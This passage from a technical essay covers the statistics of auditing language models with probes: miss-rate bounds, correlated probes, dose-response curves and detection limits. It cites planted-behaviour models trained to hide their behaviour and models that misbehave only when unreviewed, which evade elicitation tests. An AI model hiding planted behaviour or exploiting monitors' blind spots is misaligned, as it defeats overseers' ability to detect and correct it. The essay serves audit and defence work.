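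The Bayesian approach gives the unknown miss rate m a probability distribution. If the auditors start by considering every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, the density after n detections and no misses is (n + 1)(1 − m)ⁿ. Its average is 1/(n + 2), or 1/32 for 30 copies. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, explain why the average is the right number to put into Bayes' theorem. The theorem uses the probability that the probe misses the next model that has the knowledge, and when the miss rate is uncertain, that probability is the average of the possible rates, weighted by how likely each one is.

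With a 50% prior and 5% false alarms, the two choices give these results for a null on the original model:

| Copies, all detected | 95% upper bound on miss rate | Probability of presence using the bound | Average miss rate, uniform prior | Probability of presence using the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 21.4% | 8.3% | 8.1% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 9.1% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
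| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.33% | 0.35% |

With either approach, reducing the remaining doubt to a third takes about three times as many copies. A single miss raises the doubt substantially. If the probe had detected 29 of the 30 copies, the upper bound on the miss rate would have been about 15% and the average 2/32, leaving probabilities of presence of about 13% and 6%. These figures apply only to the amount of knowledge that the auditors planted.

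### What the 9% and the 3% mean

If many teams each tested 30 independent copies and used the procedure behind the 9.5% bound, at least 95% of them would get a bound at or above their probe's true miss rate. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which uses the same formula to limit false accusations of AI authorship, states that the bound is not a posterior probability. It also requires the number of trials to be fixed beforehand. Auditors who keep adding copies until the result looks good need a method designed for repeated looks at the data.

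"95% confidence" does not mean a 95% probability that this probe's miss rate is below 9.5%, let alone a 95% probability that the knowledge is absent. With 30 detections and a 90% prior probability of presence, a miss rate at the upper bound leaves a 47% probability that the knowledge is present, even though the auditors can truthfully report 95% confidence in their bound.

The 9.1% in the table has a reasonable interpretation, although it mixes the two approaches. For a fixed prior and false-alarm rate, a higher miss rate means a higher probability of presence, so an upper bound on the miss rate gives an upper bound on the probability that auditors would calculate if they knew the true miss rate. This protects them against having been lucky with their 30 copies, and they don't have to defend any opinion about miss rates. But the 95% level is only a convention. With the same 30 detections,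 the 99% upper bound on the miss rate is 14%, which gives a 13% probability of presence.

Winkler and colleagues argue that cautious inputs of this kind can mislead by making a dangerous condition look less likely. Their example is Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme. About 13,000 healthy babies had already been tested without a false positive. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000, and at that upper limit Casey had about a 2% chance of having the disorder. Before seeing the data, Winkler and colleagues had estimated the rate at about 1 in 1,000. After the 13,000 correct results, their average estimate was 1 in 14,000, which gave Casey a 5.3% chance of having the disorder.

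In the chemistry audit, the bound errs in the safer direction, since overestimating the miss rate overestimates the chance that unwanted knowledge remains. But it is still a worst case. If the auditors need to compare what would be lost by withholding the model with the expected harm of releasing it, they need the expected miss rate.

The average also has a weakness, because it depends on what the auditors believed about miss rates before making any copies. A uniform prior puts half the probability on miss rates above 50%, so it is less neutral than it sounds. Statisticians also use the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1. For 30 detections it gives an average miss rate of 1.6%, about half the uniform figure. Priors with even more weight near 0 and 1 can bring the average arbitrarily close to zero. Winkler and colleagues conclude that no prior is uninformative when the count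 is zero, and that people should use what they know. If similar probes have missed about 2 planted models in 10, and the auditors give that experience the weight of ten trials, then after 30 more detections their average is 2/40, or 5%, and the probability of presence is 5.0%.

Under the uniform prior, the two approaches differ less than they seem to. The confidence bound alone doesn't justify saying there is a 95% probability that the miss rate is below 9.5%, but under this prior the probability is 95.5%. The 9% and 3% figures differ mainly because the first uses the upper end of the plausible range of miss rates and the second uses the average. Auditors could report the average as their best estimate, state the prior they used, and give the bound to show how much higher the miss rate could be.

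### Why thirty copies may count as fewer

Both calculations assume that each plant is an independent trial. Auditors on a budget will be tempted to plant many items in each copy, since training another copy costs much more than writing another document. But items in the same copy share a training run, so if that run stored everything in a form the probe can't read, the probe will miss them all.

The usual correction is the design effect, which the statistician Leslie Kish introduced for surveys in 1965. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to language models. Let B be the number of observations in each cluster, and let ρ be the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between clusters. Then

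design effect = 1 + (B − 1)ρ

and dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If ρ is 0, every observation counts in full. If ρ is 1, each cluster counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) points out for groups of related test questions.

Even a moderate correlation between observations can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, collected 2,400 observations, about 20 for each prompt. The intraclass correlation was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.90, so the observations were equivalent to about 407 independent ones.

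Suppose the chemistry auditors plant 30 items in each of ten copies and the probe detects all 300. If they treat the items as independent, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1.0%. With ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 9.7, which reduces the effective sample size to about 31. Putting 31 into the exact formula gives a bound of 9.2%, but Kaur warns against this shortcut because the design effect corrects the variance, while the exact formula assumes a count of independent trials. A better method is the beta-binomial model, in which each copy has its own miss rate, drawn from a common distribution. With the same ρ, it gives a bound of about 4.5%.

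The auditors also can't estimate ρ from this experiment, because if the probe finds every item in every copy, the results don't vary between copies or within them. They would need smaller plants, some of which the probe misses, to see whether the misses cluster in particular copies.

The right unit to count also depends on what a null result on the original refers to. If the auditors want to know whether the model learned one particular fact, they can count items. If they give a single verdict on whether the whole model represents experimenters' expectations, they have to count verdicts on whole copies, which gives them ten detections and an upper bound of 26%. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports a similar choice in testing an automated evaluator for false alarms. It found none in 20 components, for an upper limit of 13.9%, and none in 54 combinations of component and operating regime,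 for a limit of 5.4%. It based its verdict on the 20 components and treated the finer count as descriptive.

Kaur gives the same advice about human testers. An expert who tries a hundred attacks on a model, choosing each based on the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different tester or random seed and no information from the first. Likewise, ten probe runs on one planted copy with reshuffled notes count as only one plant.

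Even separately trained copies may not be independent. If the auditors made all of them with the same planting recipe, such as further training on stories about hopeful chemists, the copies may all store the knowledge in the same easily readable form. The copies then form a cluster with an effective sample size of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation between probe results on copies from the same recipe. This never exceeds 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.1, 30 copies are equivalent to about 8 independent ones, and 300 copies to fewer than 10. Thirty copies spread evenly over ten recipes would be equivalent to 25, for about the same amount of training. The auditors also need more than one recipe to see how much the detection rate depends on the recipe.

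A shared base model is less of a problem when the audit concerns only that model, because the auditors want to know how well the probe works there. It is more of a problem when the company wants to reuse the detection rate for its next model, because the 30 copies count as only one observation of how detection varies between base models.

Clustering does help with comparisons. *Who Gets Named* gave every language model the same prompts, so differences between prompts cancelled out when it compared models. The chemistry auditors could likewise run two candidate probes on the same copies, which would compare the probes more precisely than testing each on a separate set.

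### Ten probes with the same blind spot

Auditors can also run several probes on the original model and count the knowledge as detected if any probe finds it. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* (Pokharel, White and colleagues, 2022) applies this rule to two COVID-19 tests with assumed sensitivities of 70% and 90%. If the tests err independently, both miss an infection with probability 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so together they detect 97% of infections. Combining them also produces more false alarms.

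Independence is doing most of the work here. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, call it a strong assumption. If people whom the first test misses are also harder for the second test to detect, the second adds less than its overall sensitivity suggests. For two tests with miss rates m₁ and m₂, the probability that both miss is

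m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where φ is the correlation between their misses among true cases. Even a small φ can matter a great deal when the miss rates are low, because m₁m₂ is then tiny and the second term is not. If each of two probes misses 5% of models, they both miss 0.25% when independent, and about 0.7% when φ is only 0.1.

Correlations between AI systems can be much higher. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) measured the errors of two AI agents that sorted cases by urgency. Each was wrong in about 19 to 20% of cases. Both were wrong in 13.4% of cases, compared with 3.8% expected if their errors were independent, and the correlation was 0.61. The agents agreed on 91% of the cases where the system dangerously underestimated the urgency.

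Suppose the chemistry auditors run ten linear probes, each with a 10% miss rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, and all ten find nothing. If the auditors multiply the probes' likelihood ratios, a 50% prior that the model has the knowledge falls to about one in six billion. Now suppose that 5% of models with the knowledge encode it in a non-linear form that none of the probes can detect, and that the probes err independently on the other 95%. Each probe still misses 10% of models with the knowledge, but all ten miss together about 5% of the time. If false alarms are independent, all ten probes find nothing in only about 60% of models without the knowledge. The likelihood ratio is then 0.05/0.60, and the probability that the model has the knowledge is 7.7%, compared with 9.5% after a single probe.

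*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves a related result about automated monitors of financial markets. Suppose each monitor's measurement has one error that all the monitors share, with variance c², and another of its own, with variance d². The average of N monitors then has error variance c² + d²/N, so adding monitors shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. The paper concludes that monitors have to be diverse, because identical copies do not remove the shared error.

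Probes can share an error because of their inputs as well as their type of classifier. Ten different classifiers will all fail on notes that list only temperatures and yields. The auditors would gain more from a second set of notes, or from a non-linear probe, than from more linear probes on the same activations.

Evaluators can avoid multiplying likelihood ratios by treating the ten probes as one instrument. They run all ten on each planted copy, count the copy as detected if any probe passes its threshold, and measure the false-alarm rate of the whole set on copies without the material. The number of missed copies then reflects any correlation between the probes on those plants. If the set detects 30 independent copies out of 30, the upper bound on its miss rate is 9.5%, the same as for a single probe with that record, so 30 copies cannot support a claim of one in six billion. A blind spot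 that affects 5% of models would also fail to appear in 30 such copies about one time in five, and if the planting recipe never produces the non-linear form, no number of copies would reveal the blind spot.

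## What amount of knowledge does a null result rule out?

A detection rate applies only to the amount of material planted, called the dose. A probe that nearly always detects 1,000 planted documents about experimenters may nearly always miss ten. To say how much knowledge a model could have despite a null result, the auditors need to know how the detection rate changes with the dose.

Researchers sometimes use many documents to plant one fact. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes models trained on 10,000 synthetic documents about a single false fact. A variant that trains a model to believe facts stated in its prompt used 200 to 500 documents per fact. A chemistry model, by contrast, might learn about experimenters from a few remarks that the company failed to remove from its training data.

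### Units of dose

Auditors can count a dose in documents, repetitions, tokens or share of the training data, and these units can disagree about which of two plantings is larger. Suppose the chemistry auditors plant material in two copies as follows:

| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Different documents | 1,000 | 50 |
| Passes over each document | 1 | 20 |
| Tokens per document | 300 | 1,000 |
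| Planted tokens, counting repeats | 300,000 | 1,000,000 |
| All tokens in the training run | 300 million | 10 billion |
| Planted share of the run | 0.1% | 0.01% |

Copy A received the larger dose by number of documents and share of the run, while Copy B received more tokens and repetitions. The doses are equal when measured as documents multiplied by passes. Which copy learns more depends on how repetition and timing affect learning, which has to be tested empirically.

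The auditors must therefore choose one unit and hold the rest of the training setup fixed. In the example below, they vary the number of different 300-token documents, show each document once, and mix them into the same quantity of chemistry data each time. The number of documents, the number of tokens and their share of the training data then rise together, so the auditors can report the results in any of the three. The results do not apply to a model that saw one document 500 times.

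### From detection rates to a curve

Suppose the auditors train copies at several doses and record whether the probe detects the material in each. A dose-response curve summarises the results. Let d be the dose, f the false-alarm rate, c the highest sensitivity the probe reaches at any dose, M the midpoint and b the slope. Then

sensitivity(d) = f + (c − f) × F(d)

F(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b × log₁₀(d/M)))

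F rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at the midpoint. It depends on the logarithm of the dose because ten extra documents should matter much more to a copy that has ten than to one that has 1,000. If f is 0 and c is 1, this is ordinary logistic regression of detection on log dose, which finds the M and b that make the observed detections and misses most probable. With other values of f and c, the auditors can maximise the same probability numerically. Psychologists use curves of this form to describe how people detect faint stimuli. In *The psychometric function I*, Wichmann and Hill set the floor by how often people guess and the ceiling by how often they lapse, for example by blinking.

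Suppose the chemistry probe has a negligible false-alarm rate and no ceiling below 100%, and detects half of the copies with 100 documents and 95% of those with 1,000. A sensitivity of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the log-odds at 1,000 documents are ln 19, or 2.94. They are zero at 100 documents, so they rise by 2.94 for each tenfold increase in dose. At ten documents they are −2.94, which is a sensitivity of 5%. The curve gives a sensitivity of 18% at 30 documents and 80% at 300.

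The detection limit, the dose at which sensitivity reaches 95%, is 1,000 documents. If the model has either no knowledge or exactly 1,000 documents' worth, a null result multiplies the odds of presence by 0.05, which lowers a 50% prior to 4.8%. For 100 documents, the factor is 0.5 and the same prior falls to 33%. For ten documents, the factor is 0.95 and the prior falls to 49%. In a real audit, the auditors don't know the amount, so they have to average over the possible amounts.

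A floor above zero changes the detection rates but not these factors. With a false alarm rate f of 5% and the same F, the probe flags 9.75% of the copies with ten documents, but it would flag 5% of them without any planted material. Dividing the miss rate by 1 − f still gives 1 − F(d) when the ceiling is 100%. The auditors should measure f on copies without the material and include it in the fit. Otherwise they will mistake false alarms at low doses for weak sensitivity.

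The ceiling needs more care, because a single miss can distort the whole curve. Wichmann and Hill illustrate this with an observer who did six blocks of about 50 trials and made no errors at the strongest stimulus. They then changed one result to an error, as if the observer had blinked on the last trial and guessed wrong. With the ceiling fixed at 100%, the fitted slope fell from 1.045 to 0.560, because the original, steeper curve makes an error at the strongest stimulus almost impossible. When they let the lapse rate, which is how far the ceiling sits below 100%, vary between 0 and 6%, the fitted slope was 1.062 and the fitted lapse rate was 1.4%.

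Wichmann and Hill chose the 6% limit from experience with trained observers. Auditors have no comparable experience with planted models, so they need enough copies at very high doses to estimate the ceiling on sensitivity directly. If one copy in ten stores the knowledge in a form the probe can't read, sensitivity never rises above 90%, however much the auditors plant, so the probe has no 95% detection limit.

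### An interval for the detection limit

The fitted detection limit depends on which copies happened to give a detection. Wichmann and Hill (*The psychometric function II*) recommend a parametric bootstrap to estimate how much the limit could vary. The experimenter simulates the whole experiment thousands of times from the fitted curve, refits the curve to each simulated result, and looks at the spread of the limits. Since the true curve may differ from the fitted one, Wichmann and Hill repeat the simulation from eight nearby curves and keep the widest of the nine intervals.

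Suppose the chemistry auditors train 20 copies at each of five doses (10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 documents) and the results lie close to the example curve. Fieller's method, a quicker approximation, includes every dose at which the fitted log-odds do not differ significantly from 2.94. It gives a 95% interval for the detection limit of about 490 to 4,100 documents. Even with 100 independent copies, then, the upper end is about eight times the lower end. With 400 copies the interval is about 670 to 1,750. A cautious auditor would use the upper end, because a limit set too low would rule out amounts that the probe often misses. Setting it too high only weakens the claim.

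The doses should also cover the steep part of the curve, from rare detection to nearly certain detection. If the probe detects every copy at 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 documents, the auditors learn only that the curve rises before 1,000 documents. If they put every copy at the midpoint, they learn the midpoint but not the slope, so they cannot tell how far above the midpoint the 95% point lies.

Wichmann and Hill compared seven ways of placing six stimuli in a two-choice task, where guessing gives 50% correct. Two placements included no stimulus strong enough for 95% correct answers. With 240 trials or fewer, a slight change in the assumed curve could more than triple the width of these two placements' confidence intervals, even the intervals for the curve's midpoint. The two best placements had half their stimuli at 90% correct or higher. By this standard, the highest of the five doses above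 is too low, and the auditors should add copies at 3,000 and 10,000 documents.

The auditors won't know where the steep part of the detection curve is before they start. *Development and Validation of an RT-Droplet Digital PCR Assay*, which describes a genetic test for a virus of sheep and goats, used two stages to find it. The researchers first ran three tests at each step of a tenfold dilution series, from 10,000 down to 0.1 target molecules per microlitre, then 25 tests at each of seven levels between 0.1 and 1.5. *Simultaneous detection of human norovirus GI, GII and SARS-CoV-2* used eight dilutions with 16 tests each and fitted a logistic curve to the results. Auditors could likewise train three copies at each of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 documents, then use most of their budget on document counts where detection is neither rare nor certain.

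The sheep and goat study defined its detection limit as the lowest level with an observed detection rate of at least 95%. With 25 tests, 24 detections meet that standard, but the true rate could still be about 80%. Auditors who don't want to rely on a curve can test many copies at one dose. By the formula for zero misses, 59 detections in 59 independent copies give 95% confidence that sensitivity at that dose is at least 95%.

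A fitted limit also depends on the shape of the curve. *Real-Time PCR Assay for the Detection and Quantification of Roe Deer* reports 84 tests at each of several dilutions of deer DNA. All 84 were positive when a sample held five target molecules on average. At 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 molecules, the shares that were positive were 86.9%, 75.0%, 50.0% and 10.7%. A logistic curve fitted to these five results reaches 95% detection at about 3.4 molecules. If we assume instead that each molecule has the same independent chance of triggering a detection, the fitted curve reaches 95% at about 2.4. Both curves fit the data about equally well. The paper's simplest rule, which takes the lowest dose that every laboratory detected in every test, gives a limit of 5.

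Wichmann and Hill found the same problem in simulations. The choice of curve barely affected the uncertainty of the midpoint, but it had a large effect further from the midpoint, especially at the low end. Auditors need the 95% point and, unlike geneticists, have no theory of how detection should grow with dose. They should therefore fit more than one curve and report the highest limit among those that match the data.

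### "No more than the equivalent of 1,000 documents"

With a detection limit of 1,000 documents, the auditors can say that a null result rules out knowledge equivalent to 1,000 or more planted documents, at 95% sensitivity. If they use the upper end of the interval from 100 copies, the figure is 4,100. "Equivalent" means as easy for the probe to read as what this recipe plants with that many documents. The model could have learned little from far more than 1,000 remarks about experimenters in the chemistry data, or a lot from far fewer.

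Analytical chemists have used the same reasoning for decades. *Nomenclature in Evaluation of Analytical Methods Including Detection and Quantification Capabilities* (Currie, 1995) presents the recommendations of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, which distinguish the critical value from the detection limit. The critical value is the threshold that a measurement must pass to count as a detection, chosen so that a blank sample passes it at most 5% of the time. The detection limit is the true amount whose measurement passes this threshold 95% of the time. If the measurement error is normal with a constant standard deviation σ, the critical value is 1.645σ above the blank and the detection limit is 3.29σ above it.

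Confusing the threshold with the detection limit makes a null result seem to rule out much more than it does. Currie describes an older convention that set both at 3σ. Under that convention, blanks seldom produce a false alarm, but half of the samples containing an amount equal to the supposed detection limit go undetected. The chemistry probe's threshold on 400 held-out notes is an AUC of about 0.55, but a copy needs a true AUC of about 0.595 for the probe to detect it 95% of the time. On the example curve, these AUCs correspond to 100 and 1,000 documents.

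Currie also advises chemists to report the measured value and uncertainty of an undetected substance, rather than zero or "below the detection limit". A result below the threshold has an upper 95% limit of at most 1.645σ + 1.645σ, which is the detection limit, so "below the detection limit" describes the worst case. The chemistry probe's score of 0.52 on the original model had an upper limit of about 0.57. A model with that true AUC would pass the threshold 76% of the time, and the example curve reaches 76% at about 240 documents. If noise in the score is the only reason that copies at the same dose differ, the auditors could rule out about 240 documents' worth of knowledge instead of 1,000. If the copies also learn different amounts from the same documents, the figure is higher.

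*A Basic Guide to Real Time PCR in Microbial Diagnostics* points out that limits based on blanks suit genetic tests poorly, because at very low amounts the reaction either amplifies the target or does nothing. A probe produces a score even on a blank model, so auditors can apply Currie's method to the scores and can also fit a curve to detections and misses. But they need to calibrate the whole procedure. Currie cautions that calibrating only the instrument, and not the sample preparation, makes the detection limit look much too low. Auditors would make an equivalent mistake if they tested a probe's sensitivity at a layer already known to work when the audit has to search for one.

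Veterinary surveys face a similar problem when they try to show that a herd or a country is free of a disease. The World Organisation for Animal Health's *Animal Health Surveillance* (2022) states that scientific methods cannot make absence certain. A country instead shows, to a chosen level of confidence, that the infection is present in less than a specified proportion of the population, called the design prevalence, if at all. Meletis and colleagues write this as a hypothesis test in which the survey must reject the hypothesis that the true prevalence is at or above the design prevalence.

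OIE's *Aquatic Animal Disease Surveillance* (2024) recommends a design prevalence of 2% for individual animals when nobody has reliable information about how common the infection would be. Countries need 95% confidence, meaning a 95% probability that the survey would have detected an infection at the design prevalence. If the test is perfect, the chance that n randomly chosen animals all test negative at 2% prevalence is 0.98ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 149 animals. If the test detects only 80% of infected animals, each animal has a 1.6% chance of testing positive and the survey needs 186 animals.

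OIE also tells countries to use the test's sensitivity in apparently healthy animals. A test may work much better in visibly ill animals, but those are not the ones in the survey. Similarly, a detection rate measured on copies with 10,000 planted documents will overstate how well a probe works on a model that seems to know nothing about people.

A positive result is harder to translate into an amount. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* notes that if every test in a well-designed survey is negative, we can conclude that prevalence is below the threshold, but one positive does not show that it is above. Similarly, a detection in the chemistry model would not show that the model has 1,000 documents' worth of knowledge, since the probe detects some copies with ten documents' worth.

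Knowledge in a finished model does not spread as an infection does, so ruling out a large amount of it is no reason to think that a small amount is absent too. OIE bases the design prevalence on the lowest prevalence expected once an infection has become established. It also requires countries to have basic protections in place for a period before the survey, normally at least a year, so that an infection that arrived earlier has time to spread to the level the survey can detect. If the survey then finds nothing at 2%, there is good reason to think that the infection is absent altogether. But a chemistry model with ten documents' worth of knowledge about experimenters will still have ten documents' worth next year, and a test that only rules out 1,000 documents' worth would miss it.

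The auditors therefore have to justify the amount of knowledge they want to rule out by the harm that amount could do. Currie describes a similar case, in which a system monitors radon to predict earthquakes. The largest loss that society will accept determines the smallest earthquake the system must predict, which in turn determines the smallest amount of radon it must be able to detect. For the chemistry model, the auditors would need to know how much a model must know about experimenters to exploit their expectations, and nobody appears to have measured this.

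*Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination*, a 2026 study of polio in Nigeria, had a similar gap because no firm evidence showed how low prevalence could be while the virus kept circulating. The researchers chose a deliberately strict value and repeated the analysis with two less strict ones. Auditors can similarly report the probe's sensitivity at 10, 100 and 1,000 documents and let readers judge which amount matters.

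### Did the copies learn what the auditors planted?

A dose-response curve in documents combines two relationships. One is between the documents in the training data and the knowledge that the copy acquires, and the other is between that knowledge and detection by the probe. Let t be the share of copies at some dose that acquire the knowledge and s the probe's sensitivity among those copies. The share of all copies in which the probe reports a detection is

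t × s + (1 − t) × f

With a negligible f, a detection rate of 5% at ten documents has several possible explanations. If only 5% of the copies learned anything and the probe detected all of those, the probe is excellent, and a null result on the original model is strong evidence that it lacks knowledge of that strength. The same curve would result if every copy learned and the probe detected one in twenty, but then a null result would be almost worthless.

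The same number of documents can also produce different knowledge. *Believe It or Not* (2025) planted false facts with synthetic documents and tested how firmly models believed them. Replacing the documents' technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some tests, particularly one that confronted the model with highly technical text. It made no difference whether the documents referred to real people and institutions, fictional ones or none.

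A null result on a copy is a miss only if the copy learned the planted material, so the auditors need to check that it did. They can't use the probe for this check, because counting only the plants it finds would make its sensitivity 100% by definition. They could instead give each copy new laboratory notes that reveal what the experimenter expected, followed by the same result, and compare the probabilities the copy assigns to a surprised and an unsurprised next sentence. A plant would count as successful if the copy predicted surprise better than unplanted copies by a margin set in advance.

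Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, ran a check of this kind before testing a new audit method. The method briefly trains a small fraction of a model's parameters on examples of a suspected behaviour, to see whether the model learns it more readily than a control does. They considered 13 models from *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models that were given planted behaviours and trained not to confess them. To qualify, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and its rate had to exceed that of the original Qwen3-14B by more than 20 percentage points, even at the lower end of the 95% interval. They registered these criteria beforehand, and seven models met them. The method then distinguished all seven from the original.

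The six rejected models may not all have been failed plants. According to their documentation, one subtly favours Russian geopolitical interests and another subtly promotes itself. A model that is successfully subtle could easily show its behaviour in fewer than half of its answers. The screen was sensible for Kane and colleagues' purpose, which was a clean test of whether their method could work. They also state that they did not establish the method's false-negative or false-positive rates. Seven successes out of seven are compatible with a true success rate as low as 65%, even for models that pass the screen. If the other six do have their behaviours, the method's success rate on the 13 could be anywhere from 54%, if it misses all six, to 100%.

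Discarding planted copies that fail the behavioural check overstates the probe's sensitivity when those copies are also the hardest for the probe to detect. Suppose the chemistry auditors train 100 copies, of which 60 learn the material strongly and 40 weakly. The probe detects 90% of the strong learners and 20% of the weak ones, so its true sensitivity is 62%. The behavioural check passes 95% of the strong learners and 25% of the weak ones, which leaves 57 strong and 10 weak copies. If the check and the probe err independently within each group, the probe detects about 53 of these 67, for an apparent sensitivity of 80%.

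The bias is probably worst at low doses, where fewer copies pass the check and those that do have learned the planted material unusually well. Dropping the rest raises the curve at low doses and makes the detection limit look smaller than it is. If 5 copies out of 100 pass the check at ten documents and the probe detects all 5, an auditor could report perfect sensitivity at that dose, even though the probe might miss every copy that learned the material weakly.

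Counting the copies that failed to learn the planted knowledge makes the probe look less sensitive than it is. If 40 of the 100 copies learned nothing and the probe detects the knowledge in 90% of the others, its detection rate over all copies is about 54%. This error is safer than overstating the rate, since it makes the null result look weaker than it is, but it could also lead the auditors to reject a good probe. They should report the rate with and without the failed copies, along with how many failed at each dose. If the two rates lead to different conclusions, the audit's result depends on whether the failed copies contain the knowledge.

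Even a better check can still miss a successful plant. In a separate experiment, Kane and colleagues built five models that misbehave only when the system prompt implies that nobody will review the answers. They tried ten ways of getting the models to reveal this, with 100 answers each, and the models did so no more often than controls without the behaviour. Auditors who relied on those ten tests would have discarded all five successful plants. Auditors therefore have to run the check under the conditions in which the planted knowledge should appear, which they know because they wrote the material.

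Instead of sorting copies into successes and failures, the auditors could also plot detection against each copy's score on the behavioural check. The curve would show how much knowledge a copy must have for the probe to detect it, regardless of how many documents produced that knowledge. A null result would then rule out knowledge strong enough to reach a stated score, which is closer to what the company wants to know than a number of documents. But copies that know something without using it would still score low, and the auditors can place the original model on the same scale only if the check also works on it.

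## How does what a model learns depend on how often it sees it?

In the chemistry example, detection rises smoothly with the number of planted documents. Researchers who controlled or counted what models saw in training have found that learning rises smoothly with exposure in some settings and jumps at a threshold in others. They have also found that the same number of appearances can have almost no effect or a very large one, depending on the model's size, when the appearances occur and what else is in the training data.

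### Thresholds for linear representations

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, compared how often facts appeared in a model's training data with how the model represents them. They studied about two dozen types of fact, such as which city is a country's capital. Let s be the activations at the subject ("France") and o the activations from which the model produces the object ("Paris"). For each type of fact, they used eight examples to estimate one matrix W and one vector b such that

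o ≈ W · s + b

They then used this linear map to edit the activations of other subjects, for instance to make the model name the guitar instead of the trumpet as Miles Davis's instrument. They treated a relation as almost perfectly linear if more than 90% of such edits worked.

In OLMo-7B, relations consistently passed this mark once their subjects and objects had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and about 4,000 for OLMo-1B. The point in training when a relation reached the threshold mattered little. Across relations, the success rate of the edits correlated with the number of co-occurrences at 0.82.

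The threshold of 1,000 is an average over all the pairs in a relation, so a relation with 100 pairs would need about 100,000 co-occurrences in total. Merullo and colleagues did not vary the frequencies, and common facts may differ from rare ones in other ways. Some relations were linear at lower counts. A probe that only has to separate two groups of inputs has an easier task than this linear map, so it may also succeed at lower counts.

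Counting is harder for the kind of knowledge the chemistry auditors care about. Merullo and colleagues left out non-factual associations, such as the one between pilots and men, because they are hard to count accurately. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) estimates a model's exposure to a concept by counting the words in the concept's name, and calls this a coarse proxy that mixes up common English words with the concept. In laboratory notes, "expected" often refers to a calculated yield, and a chemist who has doubts may not use any word for doubt.

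An auditor could try to estimate from a model's representations how much data produced them. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression to do this. On relations it had not been trained on, its estimates of how often an object appeared were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time. For co-occurrences of subject and object, it was barely better than guessing the average. Individual estimates could be far off. Princess Diana appeared 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the regression estimated 5,826 when it used Prince William as the subject and 131 when it used Prince Harry.

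### Why a model may learn nothing below a threshold

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, varied how often models saw the facts they were tested on. They invented biographies with five facts about each person, such as birth city and employer, and mixed them into ordinary web text. They then tested whether models could exactly complete sentences such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

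A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 10% to 25% of its training data. Its accuracy began to improve steadily only above 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, accuracy stayed near zero up to a share of 30% and reached 80% at a share of 40%. At a share of 20%, the smaller model's accuracy was still near zero even after Gu and colleagues kept training it until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times.

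Their explanation is that a model has limited storage and uses it where it reduces prediction error most. Suppose a model can store M bits. Let r be the biographies' share of the training data and p the frequency of each fact within the biographies. Each bit that the model spends on the biographies lowers its average loss, a measure of prediction error, by rp. The return on web text diminishes, because the model learns the most useful patterns first. If the loss on web text falls with storage as C + A/M^α, where C, A and α are constants, one more bit spent on web text lowers the average loss by

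(1 − r) × αA / M^(α+1)

As long as this is more than rp, the best use of every bit is web text, and the model stores nothing about the biographies. Once M is large enough for the return on web text to fall to rp, additional storage goes to the biographies until the model has learned all of them. When r is small, this gives a threshold for how frequent a fact must be in the whole training data:

threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

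The argument assumes an ideal learner that has trained for long enough. To test it on real models, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups with different frequencies and looked for the frequency at which accuracy fell below 80%. This threshold fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 1.152, fairly close to the 1.283 they predicted from the loss on web text. At the measured exponent, a model ten times as large can learn facts about 14 times as rare. The chemistry auditors therefore can't save money by planting material in a much smaller version of the model, because it might learn nothing from remarks about experimenters that taught the original a good deal.

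The argument also implies that deleting some of the biographies can increase what a model learns, since the remaining ones then appear more often. Gu and colleagues raised accuracy from near zero to 39.8% by keeping only 56% of the 1.28 million biographies, but accuracy remained near zero when they kept 62.5%. For the chemistry audit, 1,000 documents about 1,000 different habits of experimenters may be a much smaller dose than 1,000 documents about one habit.

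### What a step does to a fitted curve

Suppose the chemistry copies learn nothing from fewer than 200 documents and learn the material well from more. If the auditors train 20 copies at each of their five doses, the probe detects none of the copies trained on 10, 30 or 100 documents and all of those trained on 300 or 1,000. A logistic curve fits these results better the steeper it is, so there is no best slope, and any midpoint between 100 and 300 documents fits equally well. Software may still report a slope and a detection limit, but neither would mean much. The auditors would do better to report that the probe detected all 20 copies trained on 300 documents, give the exact bound on the miss rate, and train more copies at doses between 100 and 300.

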